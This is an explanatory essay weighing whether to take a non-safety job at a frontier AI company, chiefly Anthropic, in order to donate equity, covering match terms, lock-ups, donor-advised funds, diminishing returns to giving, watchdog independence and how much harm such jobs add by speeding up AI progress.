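# Taking a non-safety job at a frontier AI company in order to donate the equity

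## What earning to give at an AI company means, and how the equity donations work

Earning to give means choosing a job mainly for its pay in order to donate a large part of it. The phrase comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money or effort can do the most good. The usual example was once a banker or trader who lived modestly and paid for malaria nets. In the 2020s, some effective altruists began to consider jobs at frontier AI companies instead. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They pay their staff partly in equity, meaning company stock or rights to it, which employees earn over several years. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026).

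Many of these donors worry about AI, which makes their case stranger than the banker's. Some of them work on safety inside the companies. Others take, or consider, a non-safety role, meaning a job whose main purpose is not to reduce catastrophic risk. These roles include capabilities research (making the models more able), product, sales, fundraising, HR and operations. A person in such a role helps the company grow and hopes that donating the stock will do more good than the work does harm. Some jobs are hard to classify, such as that of an engineer who keeps the computing clusters running for safety researchers and everyone else, but most jobs at an AI company are clearly non-safety.

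People who fear an AI catastrophe think companies may build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make those systems reliably do what their makers intend, or how to keep them from people who would use them to kill on a large scale. Solving these problems takes time, because researchers have to find methods and try them on real models, and governments have to write rules and staff the agencies that enforce them. Acceleration, which means bringing forward the arrival of very powerful AI, leaves less time for this work. Progress at one company also pushes its rivals to hurry, so the total time lost can be greater than the time lost to that company's progress alone. People disagree widely about how much a single employee adds to the pace, and some doubt that speed does any harm when the faster company is also the more careful one.

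### The argument for taking the job

The case for earning to give at an AI company rests on four premises:

1. The job yields a large counterfactual donation.
2. The donation does much good.
3. The job does little harm.
4. Good of this kind may be weighed against harm of that kind.

A counterfactual donation is the amount that reaches charity only because the donor took the job. It is usually smaller than the total donated. An engineer who turned down Anthropic might have earned well at another technology company and donated from that salary, and Anthropic would have filled the post with someone else, perhaps someone who also gives.

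Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would have done the same work had the candidate declined. Declining prevents little harm if the runner-up is nearly as good at the job, and accepting adds little money if the runner-up would also donate. The argument for taking the job therefore depends on the candidate being easier to replace as an employee than as a donor. A company can find another competent recruiter or account manager within weeks, while few of the other applicants may plan to give away a large part of their stock. This difference is probably smaller for the best-paid people, because a company offers its largest grants to those it would find hardest to replace. The employees with the most to donate may therefore also be those whose work makes the most difference to the company.

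The good a donation does depends on its marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar given to a cause rather than the average dollar. The first $100 million given to a cause can do a lot of good even if the next $100 million would do little.

It helps to write the comparison down. Let *D* be the counterfactual donation in dollars, *v* the marginal value of a dollar, and *H* the expected harm of taking the job, measured in the same units as the good. If good and harm of these kinds may be weighed, the job comes out ahead when

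*D* × *v* > *H*

and the harm does not have to be small in absolute terms, only smaller than the good. If they may not be weighed, the sum is beside the point. Someone might hold, for example, that it is wrong to help endanger people in order to pay for their protection. On that view *H* has to be close to zero on its own account, however large *D* grows. So the claim that the job does little harm carries much more of the load for a person who rejects weighing than for one who accepts it.

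*D* is the easiest of these quantities to determine, because it depends largely on written terms that set how much stock an employee may donate, what the company adds, and when the shares can be transferred.

### How Anthropic's programme works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the scheme behind most of the recent interest. Employees pledge part of an equity grant to charity, and Anthropic matches the gift with shares of its own. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that people hired in 2024 or earlier get a 3:1 match on up to half their equity, meaning the company adds three shares for each one given, and that later hires get a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. Anthropic filed the plan documents with its S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a stock market listing. Canelakes's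 *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), which draws on those documents, reports that longer-tenured employees get the 3:1 rate and newer ones the 1:1 rate, and that about half of the staff take part. With some 5,300 employees, that makes more than 2,500 donors.

Anthropic reduced its donation match for new employees but kept the old rate for earlier staff. Most of the pledged stock still seems to be matched at the old rate. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and will receive about $53 billion in matches. That is an average match of 2.3 shares for each share pledged. Since there are only two rates, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must be matched at the higher one.

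It is less certain whether people who join after the November 2026 listing will get any match. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, Field's November 2025 report for The Verge, quoted Anthropic's careers page as offering a 1:1 match for "up to 25% of your equity grant", but Anthropic made that offer to recruits a year before the listing, while it was still private. The plan documents show that the 1:1 rate still applied to newer employees when Anthropic filed them, so the natural assumption is that later hires will get it too. But Anthropic has already cut the terms for new staff once, and a candidate who is counting on the match would be safer getting it in writing before accepting.

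Employees who pledge equity must still wait for it to vest, or become their own, which happens in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves early forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Unvested equity is the usual form of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay that makes it costly to leave a job. A donor who leaves early also loses the donations that equity would have funded and the company's match on them.

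The listing added another delay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. Most existing holders are under a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. According to Canelakes, it lasts up to 180 days, until the middle of May 2027, and could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring. This will hardly affect someone who joins in December 2026, since they will have little vested stock before then, but current staff who want to donate sooner will have to wait.

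Once the shares can be transferred, the employee usually moves them to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor later recommends grants. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. AsiaOne also reports that the company pays its match in Class N common stock. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no vote, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated third party. A fund that receives them can therefore sell them at the market price.

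Employees can generally avoid capital gains tax by donating shares instead of cash. An employee who first sells stock that has risen in value owes tax on the gain and can donate only what is left. If they donate the stock itself, they generally owe no tax on that gain, and neither does the fund when it sells, because the fund is part of a charity. US donors can usually also deduct the market value of stock they have held for more than a year, within annual limits.

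In the final step, the donor recommends a recipient for a grant, the fund's managers check that it qualifies, and the fund sends the money. The programme limits the match to 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the US tax code that covers charities. They may publish research, train people and do a limited amount of lobbying, but they may not support candidates for office. This restriction matters to donors who care about AI risk, since some of them think political work is the best use of additional money. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards, and Canelakes classes that gift as policy spending rather than charity. An employee who wanted to support such work would have to sell some of their unmatched stock, pay the tax and give from what was left.

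### What binds the donors

Once an employee transfers shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund owns them, and the employee cannot take them back or spend them on anything but charity. Before the transfer, what the employee owes depends on their agreement with the company, so outsiders should not assume that "pledged" stock is money charities already own. Even after the transfer, the money can sit in the fund for a decade, because donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, whereas US law makes private foundations pay out around 5% of their assets a year.

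The co-founders' pledge is separate from the employees' programme, though news reports often mention them together. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, this was worth $112 billion, more than the employees' pledges and the company's match combined. But the founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, when the filing came out, that they could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. The company does not match their gifts. Their lock-up is also longer, lasting up to 365 days from the November 18 prospectus, with some shares eligible for release at around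 180 days.

The founders would lose little power by giving their stock away. A special share, which they hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. According to Sataua, a founder can retain a say in how those votes are cast while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the listing. A founder could therefore keep the promise in full and still help steer the company, which removes one motive for breaking the promise.

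A new employee can add only their own donation and the match it draws, so a candidate's calculation should exclude the founders' money. Whether the founders donate it does not depend on who takes the next job in sales. For the same reason, the calculation should exclude the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund that holds 5% of Anthropic's shares for charitable purposes.

### What the terms are worth to one employee

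In this example, two employees each hold 100,000 vested shares worth $9 million, at a price of $90 per share, roughly where the stock traded in its first days. One employee joined in 2024 or earlier, the other later, and both pledge the most that the company will match.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier (3:1, up to half) | Joined later (1:1, up to a quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares ($4.5 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.25 million) |
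| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares ($13.5 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.25 million) |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares ($18 million) | 50,000 shares ($4.5 million) |
| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares ($4.5 million) | 75,000 shares ($6.75 million) |

On the old terms, charity receives twice the value of the employee's whole holding and the employee keeps half of it, whereas on the new terms charity receives only half the value of the holding. Even if the later hire gave away all 100,000 shares, only the first 25,000 would be matched. Charity would then receive 125,000 shares, or $11.25 million, which is still well short of what it receives when the early hire gives half.

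The dollar figures depend on the share price. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. That drop would have reduced the early hire's gift from $22.3 million to $17.5 million, though nobody under the lock-up could have given at either price.

The example still overstates what a newcomer could give, because a grant that once bought 100,000 shares now buys far fewer. Companies generally set a grant in dollars and convert it into shares at the current price. Suppose two people each received a $1 million grant, one when a share was worth $3 (an invented figure) and the other at the current price of $90. The early hire got about 333,000 shares, which are now worth $30 million, and the maximum pledge with its match sends $60 million to charity. The new hire gets about 11,000 shares, and the maximum pledge with its match sends $500,000. The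 early hire's grant therefore sends 120 times as much to charity. The better match accounts for a factor of four, and the rise in the share price for a factor of 30.

The tens of millions of dollars that some early employees have to give are a poor guide to what the next hire will have. Another thirtyfold rise from the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic a $45 trillion company, worth more than the United States produces in a year. Some people who expect AI to transform the economy would not rule that out, but an ordinary estimate should not assume it. Even people who joined shortly before the listing have gained far less than early employees. Sataua's figures for the founders' holdings imply a price of about $59 a share in the last private funding round, so stock granted at that price was up only about 50% at $90.

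A more realistic estimate for a newcomer is based on the size of the grant. If an Anthropic hire received stock at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year and the price stayed flat, the maximum matched pledge would send $750,000 to charity for each year's stock, half of it from the company. But a few enormous packages raise that average considerably, and many people in operations or HR will receive much less.

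The counterfactual donation is lower still, because the runner-up for the job might also have donated. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme. If the runner-up had an even chance of making the same pledge, the expected gain to charity from hiring the committed donor falls from $750,000 to $375,000 a year, before subtracting anything the donor would have given from another job. The even chance is a rough guess, because the participation figure includes early employees with a far better match, and many participants may pledge less than the maximum. A donor who would also give heavily from the unmatched three quarters of the stock is more likely to be unusual.

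### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

For a long time, the obstacle at OpenAI was getting permission to donate equity at all. The company held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, in which staff could give some of their vested equity to charity, but then stopped. Field reported that OpenAI told employees to expect another round soon after a share sale in early 2024, and then put the plan on hold indefinitely. In messages around that time, the company wrote that rounds would probably be open to "active employees only" and were "not guaranteed to happen", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees therefore might be left with valuable stock that they could not give away.

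OpenAI could do this because employees needed its approval to transfer their units. According to AllMind's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, a digest of press reporting, OpenAI said it had to keep tight control over its list of shareholders while it had the unusual structure of a for-profit business under a nonprofit parent. Management wanted to close its funding round and finish converting the business first. The digest also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not want certain nonprofits focused on AI safety among its owners.

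The window finally opened in November 2025, after the restructuring, to current and former employees with eligible shares. Participants had to choose an amount and settle the details in much less than the 20 business days that US rules require for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from staff. OpenAI urged them by email to consult a tax or financial adviser, which some found hard to arrange in time. One of Field's sources said the company was about 18 months late and had used the chance to donate equity as a recruiting tool. The delay did raise the value of the shares people had left to donate. The share price was about $483, up from about $430 in a sale the month before.

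In that earlier sale, in October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of about $11 million each, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Some then put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Field's report mentions no company match. A person who joined OpenAI in 2022 intending to give stock every year could have gone three years without being able to give any, whatever the shares were worth on paper.

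Google DeepMind is the simplest of the three because its staff receive publicly traded stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Subject to insider trading rules, employees can sell vested shares or give them to a donor-advised fund at a known price, without waiting for the company to open a sale or donation window. Alphabet is not known to offer anything on the scale of Anthropic's match in shares. It was also among the world's most valuable companies long before the current boom, so a new stock grant is more like salary than a stake in a start-up, and a donor can predict the value of the gift with some confidence.

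## What the donated money is worth to the causes that receive it

How much good a new hire's donation can do depends partly on the far larger sum that other people have already pledged. Canelakes noted that TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matches assumed a share price of about $95. That implies about 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching ones, or 800 million in total. Anthropic closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), which makes those shares worth about $97 billion. In late November, the stock briefly fell to $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the same shares were worth about $59 billion.

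People on effective altruist forums had expected much less. A 2025 calculation, made when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company and that half of this had vested. If a fifth of them gave away a fifth of their shares within four years, the total would be $360 million before any match. The $23 billion in pledges is 64 times as much. Nearly all of the difference is explained by Anthropic's valuation, which has risen about 25-fold since then, and by the share of staff who joined the programme, which was about half instead of a fifth. The comparison is loose because the calculation estimated gifts, while the $23 billion is the amount pledged.

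Little of this money has moved so far. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Their donor-advised funds reportedly sold only about $250 million of stock in that round.

Charities will also receive money from other AI fortunes over the same years, including the founders' 80% pledges, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to the Associated Press. This money doesn't count towards *D*, but it is relevant to *v* because it will go to some of the same causes.

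### Why the next dollar may do less good

Charities and grantmakers tend to fund their best projects first, so each further dollar usually buys a little less. A rule of thumb is that doubling a cause's funding halves the value of the next dollar. Under this rule, the total good grows with the logarithm of the funding *F*, and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*F*.

By one rough estimate, philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. About three quarters of it will come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If a third of the employees' $97 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $3.2 billion a year and triple the field's funding, so the next dollar would do a third as much good as it does now. The $750,000 a year that a new hire's matched pledge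 sends to charity would then achieve what $250,000 achieves today. The share and the ten years are guesses, but *v* could fall by more than this without extreme assumptions.

The rule also implies that a rising share price increases the good a gift does by less than it increases the gift's size. If Anthropic's stock doubles, the hire's gift doubles, but so do the gifts of everyone else who holds the stock. In a cause funded entirely by Anthropic shares, each dollar would then do half as much good, so the hire's gift would do the same good as before. AI safety does not depend on one company to that extent, but its funders are less diversified than they seem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Associated Press reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

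More money also makes the people who can spend it well more valuable. If funding triples while the number of capable researchers and managers grows slowly, good projects will be delayed for lack of people to run them. Someone who could start a safety organisation or do its research has more reason to do that work, and less reason to earn to give, than in 2023. This doesn't apply to a salesperson whose skills the safety field can hardly use.

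How quickly the value of extra donations falls depends on the cause. It should fall slowly in global poverty, where the need is enormous and some charities can repeat the same programme many times. GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households, and its next million recipients will probably gain about as much as the last million did. Recipients need mobile phones to get the payments, so the charity has been building a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. Planning can solve practical problems like this, and cash transfers set a minimum for what a donated dollar can achieve.

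The Center for Global Development, a think tank, takes a similar view of the wider field. Its *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* points to large organisations that already run programmes and to intermediaries that can pass money on. Others doubt that the money can be spent well so soon. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says the new capital could support 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, and predicts that it will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* argues that the field is not ready and needs people to start much larger projects.

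These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a charity that cannot use $100 million this year may be able to in 2029. Coefficient Giving is already preparing to expand. It raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it "might grow a lot". The prospect of later growth is less reassuring for AI safety, because a research group needs years to train good staff and donors who worry about AI do not think they have many years.

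Political work may stay short of money for longer, because the company match does not cover it. US law also caps what one person may give directly to a federal candidate, so a few very rich donors cannot replace a large number of ordinary ones. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom AI safety advocates favour. One safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to such causes in 2025, more than he earned that year.

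This is a good reason to donate but a weaker reason to join an AI company, because someone with a decent salary from any employer can donate up to the limit for a candidate. Equity helps more with advocacy groups that may accept unlimited sums, even without the match.

### When the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, director of SecureBio Detection, which monitors for dangerous new pathogens, argued in December 2025 that donors should give before the Anthropic money arrives. Suppose a charity expects to raise $2 million this year and $20 million next year. A $200,000 gift would increase its funding by 10% this year but only 1% next year. By the rule of thumb, a dollar given now does ten times as much good as one given next year. Early money can also pay for the managers and systems a charity needs to spend later money well.

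A person who joins Anthropic in December 2026 cannot follow this advice with company stock. New grants usually start to vest after a year, so the first matched gift would come in late 2027, some months after the lock-up ends for current staff and during the wave of donations from them. The new hire could give sooner from salary or savings, but so could someone with a well-paid job elsewhere.

The delay matters more to people who expect AI to advance quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its Q3.5 Timelines Update (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, the new hire's first gifts would reach charities around the time AI took over much of the research the gifts were meant to influence. The charities would then need more time to recruit people and get results. Donor-advised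 funds can add years to the delay. A donor who gave away 5% of the original sum each year, as a private foundation might, would have given away only 15% after three years.

*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* is an essay by a former start-up employee who has most of their likely lifetime donations in such a fund. It offers a simple model for choosing a faster rate, in which the donor aims to give the same amount every year until the singularity, the point after which the writer expects money to stop mattering. If the donor knew that this was four years away, they would give a quarter of the fund each year. Since nobody knows the date, the donor has to weigh the risk of still having money when it stops mattering against the risk of running out before then.

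Some donors with short timelines would still hold a lot of money back, because they expect AI systems to become good enough to do safety research and want philanthropists to be able to buy the computing power to run them. That could absorb tens of billions of dollars, which would also address much of the worry about diminishing value. But this works only if companies will sell computing power when they most want it for themselves, and if safety researchers can trust the models' work. Few people have studied either question closely, so a candidate should not rely heavily on this use of the money yet.

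### Where the money may go

Anthropic's employees have said little publicly about what they will fund. Most predictions rest on the company's ties to effective altruism, whose donors have favoured AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The connection is unusual, but 30 people are about 1% of the 2,500 or more who now take part in the donation programme.

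The money seems most likely to go to AI safety, because many of the donors work on AI and think about its risks. Within AI safety, Transformer expected it to go mainly to technical alignment research, tests of dangerous capabilities and practical proposals for governing AI. Donors who do not want to choose charities themselves may rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving, and much of their money could then pay for malaria medicine, bed nets and childhood vaccines.

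Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that animal charities also hope to receive some of the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. But he had been in touch with only a couple of Anthropic employees, which is not much to base a forecast on. Some of the money will go to causes that effective altruists rarely mention. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

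This uncertainty is less of a problem for the candidate than for the charities, because the candidate can wait to see which causes their colleagues neglect before choosing where to give. A donor who cares about both AI safety and global health can give to whichever has the better projects left to fund, while one who cares only about AI risk has fewer options if many others are funding the same work.

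### Safety groups that depend on the companies' staff

Some of the nonprofits most likely to receive this money also evaluate the company it came from. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, to recommend that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Under the policy, these reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, pointed out that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that relied on these donations might soften its findings to avoid upsetting donors, and outsiders might distrust the findings even if it didn't.

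Organisations have responded in different ways, according to Transformer:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says that in practice it has been stricter than this and has turned down donations.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate money from frontier AI developers and does not currently accept personal gifts from their employees either.
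- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

These rules make some of the new hire's money less useful. An engineer at a bank can donate to Tarbell but could no longer do so after moving to Anthropic. METR's written rule would seem to allow a gift from a junior sales employee, though its stricter practice may not. If more watchdogs adopt rules like Tarbell's, they will need donors from outside the industry, and a dollar from the bank engineer could be worth more to them than several from the AI company's staff.

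A second fear is that the companies' critics will get little or nothing. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, and MIRI also argues that companies should stop. Transformer called it reasonable to suspect that neither would receive much of the Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A grantmaker could also turn PauseAI down because it disagrees with the strategy, but the effect on the field could be similar. People who took jobs at Anthropic generally think that building powerful AI is acceptable, so they are unlikely to give generously to a campaign to stop it.

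Other donors could offset this to some extent. If Anthropic's staff pay for technical research, people outside the company can spend more on its critics. More donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which has acknowledged that AI safety funding is concentrated in its hands and has asked others to correct its blind spots. This works only if the new donors decide independently. Many of them share a social circle and a view of AI with the people who run the safety groups, so several thousand donors could make much the same choices as a single donor would.

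Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand distant poverty. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability.

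An employee who disagrees with most colleagues about where to give could do an unusual amount of good with a donation. If few colleagues would fund MIRI, little other Anthropic money would go there, so a gift to it could make more difference. The company would also match the gift if MIRI qualified under the programme's rules. The candidate would need to be fairly sure they would still want to make that gift after several years at the company.

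Seeking donations can also distort how charities behave. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that every charity has a reason to pitch Anthropic's staff directly, even if all charities would be better off showing restraint, and that fundraisers may be less than honest in order to win gifts. Effective altruist charities have often told their funders frankly what is going badly, and funders use that information to decide which projects deserve more money. If charities start telling Anthropic's staff what they want to hear, those donors will make worse choices and *v* will fall.

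### Whether the donors follow through

Newly rich technology founders have a mixed record of giving. Bill Gates and the Hewlett-Packard co-founder Bill Hewlett set up large foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took up public philanthropy. Most billionaires turned to charity only long after their companies went public. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg were exceptions, starting their charitable organisations at about the time Facebook listed. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make these donors act faster.

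Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, also expects Anthropic's staff to give quickly, but his company sells donor-advised funds to them. David Callahan, who edits the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, was more cautious. He said in Transformer that the very rich often give little or nothing in the early years because they are busy and have to work out what to support, though he thought Anthropic's donors would eventually give more. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, pointed to "value drift", in which people lose the ideals that led them to make a promise.

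Most of this evidence concerns billionaires who could change their minds without losing a match. An Anthropic employee on the old terms who breaks a pledge keeps one share for every four that charity loses, which should deter anyone who joined in order to give. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, the more likely failure is that the money sits there while the donor puts off choosing a charity. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a long delay may be nearly as bad as a broken pledge.

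If many of Anthropic's donors are slow to give or change their minds, the causes will have less money and each dollar from a reliable donor will do more good. But a candidate who counts on this, expecting colleagues with the same pay and ideals to delay or back out, has some reason to expect the same of themselves.

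## Whether a non-safety job at an AI company does harm

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, reviews jobs at AI companies in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its central judgement is that most of these jobs, even those unrelated to research, help the company build more powerful models sooner. Researchers and engineers speed up progress directly, while people in other non-safety roles do so by winning customers and investors or helping the company run smoothly. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, all of these jobs do some harm.

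80,000 Hours thinks some safety and security roles at these companies are among the best jobs for reducing the risk. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model probably does good even if the employer is irresponsible, but the value of a press officer's work depends almost entirely on whether the company deserves to succeed. 80,000 Hours recommends "steering clear" of non-safety roles unless you trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". Believing only that Anthropic is less reckless than its rivals would not meet that standard.

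Some non-safety roles probably do more harm than others. 80,000 Hours thought that scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) did the most to bring powerful AI closer. It worried less about work done after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning or building products. But 80,000 Hours last revised the review substantially in August 2024, and this ranking is now partly out of date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as one of the techniques behind the latest rapid gains. Companies mostly apply it after the main training, so an engineer on a "post-training" team may now be working on a leading source of progress.

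Product and sales jobs still look less harmful than research, but they help to pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. The company will have to earn or raise the difference. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $3.2 million per employee. Many customers would have come anyway, so a typical salesperson adds less revenue than their sales total, but a good one could still add more than their own stock is worth.

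Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many people who worry about AI fear this step most, because models could then improve faster than anyone could check them. If Mowshowitz is right, a salesperson at Anthropic is helping to fund the development of self-improving AI.

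### What 80,000 Hours has said since 2024

80,000 Hours now lists only safety, policy and security roles from the three companies on its job board, with 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used to list some non-safety roles too, because it thought they could be the best career step for some readers. It narrowed its OpenAI listings in 2024, after losing confidence that the company would put safety first. The board is for jobs in which people do good directly or build useful skills, so when 80,000 Hours leaves a job off, it is not judging whether people should take that job in order to donate.

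80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) that it would stop posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager now expected powerful AI soon and wrote of an "all-hands-on-deck situation". Expecting powerful AI soon is a reason to work on the risks. It also makes acceleration look worse, because the manager thought that things were unlikely to go well by default with so little time left. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, took a similar view in a May interview with Qureshi (2026). He advised people who were not changing careers to donate, spread ideas and build political support for a possible pause, since companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily.

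80,000 Hours also advises people who already work at AI companies, or soon will, including those in operations. In *What should you do next?*, it tells them they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". So it would rather help current staff use their position than tell them all to resign, but it has not withdrawn its advice against joining in a non-safety role.

80,000 Hours discloses its ties to Anthropic in a footnote to the review. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The advice to avoid most jobs at AI companies hardly serves Anthropic's interests, but readers might be more wary of the review's favourable comments about the company.

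### Whether somebody else would do the work anyway

The classic defence of taking a harmful job in order to donate comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he imagined Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give more to charity. If she turned the job down, another engineer would take it and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and it helps the people her donations reach. Those donations would not happen without her, because the typical high earner gives very little.

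MacAskill's argument depends on Sophie doing no more harm than her replacement would. 80,000 Hours used replaceability in its early advice, sometimes as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for making the idea sound too simple. A company may be unable to fill the post with anyone else at the same salary. If it can, its first choice will usually do the job better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the job is harmful. In its later review, 80,000 Hours added that AI companies' high pay and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent.

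The replaceability argument works best if the person hired is no better than the runner-up, but someone who takes the job to donate wants to be good at it, because better performance brings more stock. Sophie could try to emit less carbon than another engineer would, but an AI researcher who deliberately worked slowly would be cheating their employer and probably wouldn't stay employed for long.

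The runner-up for the job will also work somewhere else. If an engineer leaves a bank to join Anthropic and the runner-up joins OpenAI, the AI industry has gained one engineer, even though Anthropic would have filled the post anyway. This matters less if the new hire comes from another AI company, since the industry may then gain nobody.

MacAskill could assume that Sophie's replacement would give almost nothing, but at Anthropic the runner-up might well have donated too. Let *u* be the chance that the job would stay empty without the candidate, and let *r* be the share of the candidate's work that a replacement would do. The candidate then adds 1 − (1 − *u*) × *r* of the job's harm. They add 1 − (1 − *u*) × *p* of the donation, where *p* is the chance that the replacement would have donated the same amount. The table uses the earlier rough guess of 50% for *p* and invented values for the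 rest.

| | Chance the job stays empty (*u*) | Replacement's output (*r*) | Share of harm added | Share of gift added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 10% | 90% | 19% | 55% |
| Specialist researcher | 30% | 60% | 58% | 65% |

Replaceability still strengthens the recruiter's case for taking the job, because the recruiter adds over half of the gift but only a fifth of the harm. It does little for the researcher, who adds almost the same share of each. Both would add the whole gift if their replacements never donated, so the generosity of Anthropic's other staff weakens the case for joining them. A replacement at OpenAI may be less likely to donate, but the gift would be smaller without a donation match.

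### How much one person adds

Even if nobody else would have filled the job, one person may hardly affect the pace of such a large industry. One respondent to a survey that 80,000 Hours quotes in its review noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so another researcher would add only 1/6,000. If the combined work of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees brought powerful AI forward by a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, each employee's equal share would be about 100 minutes.

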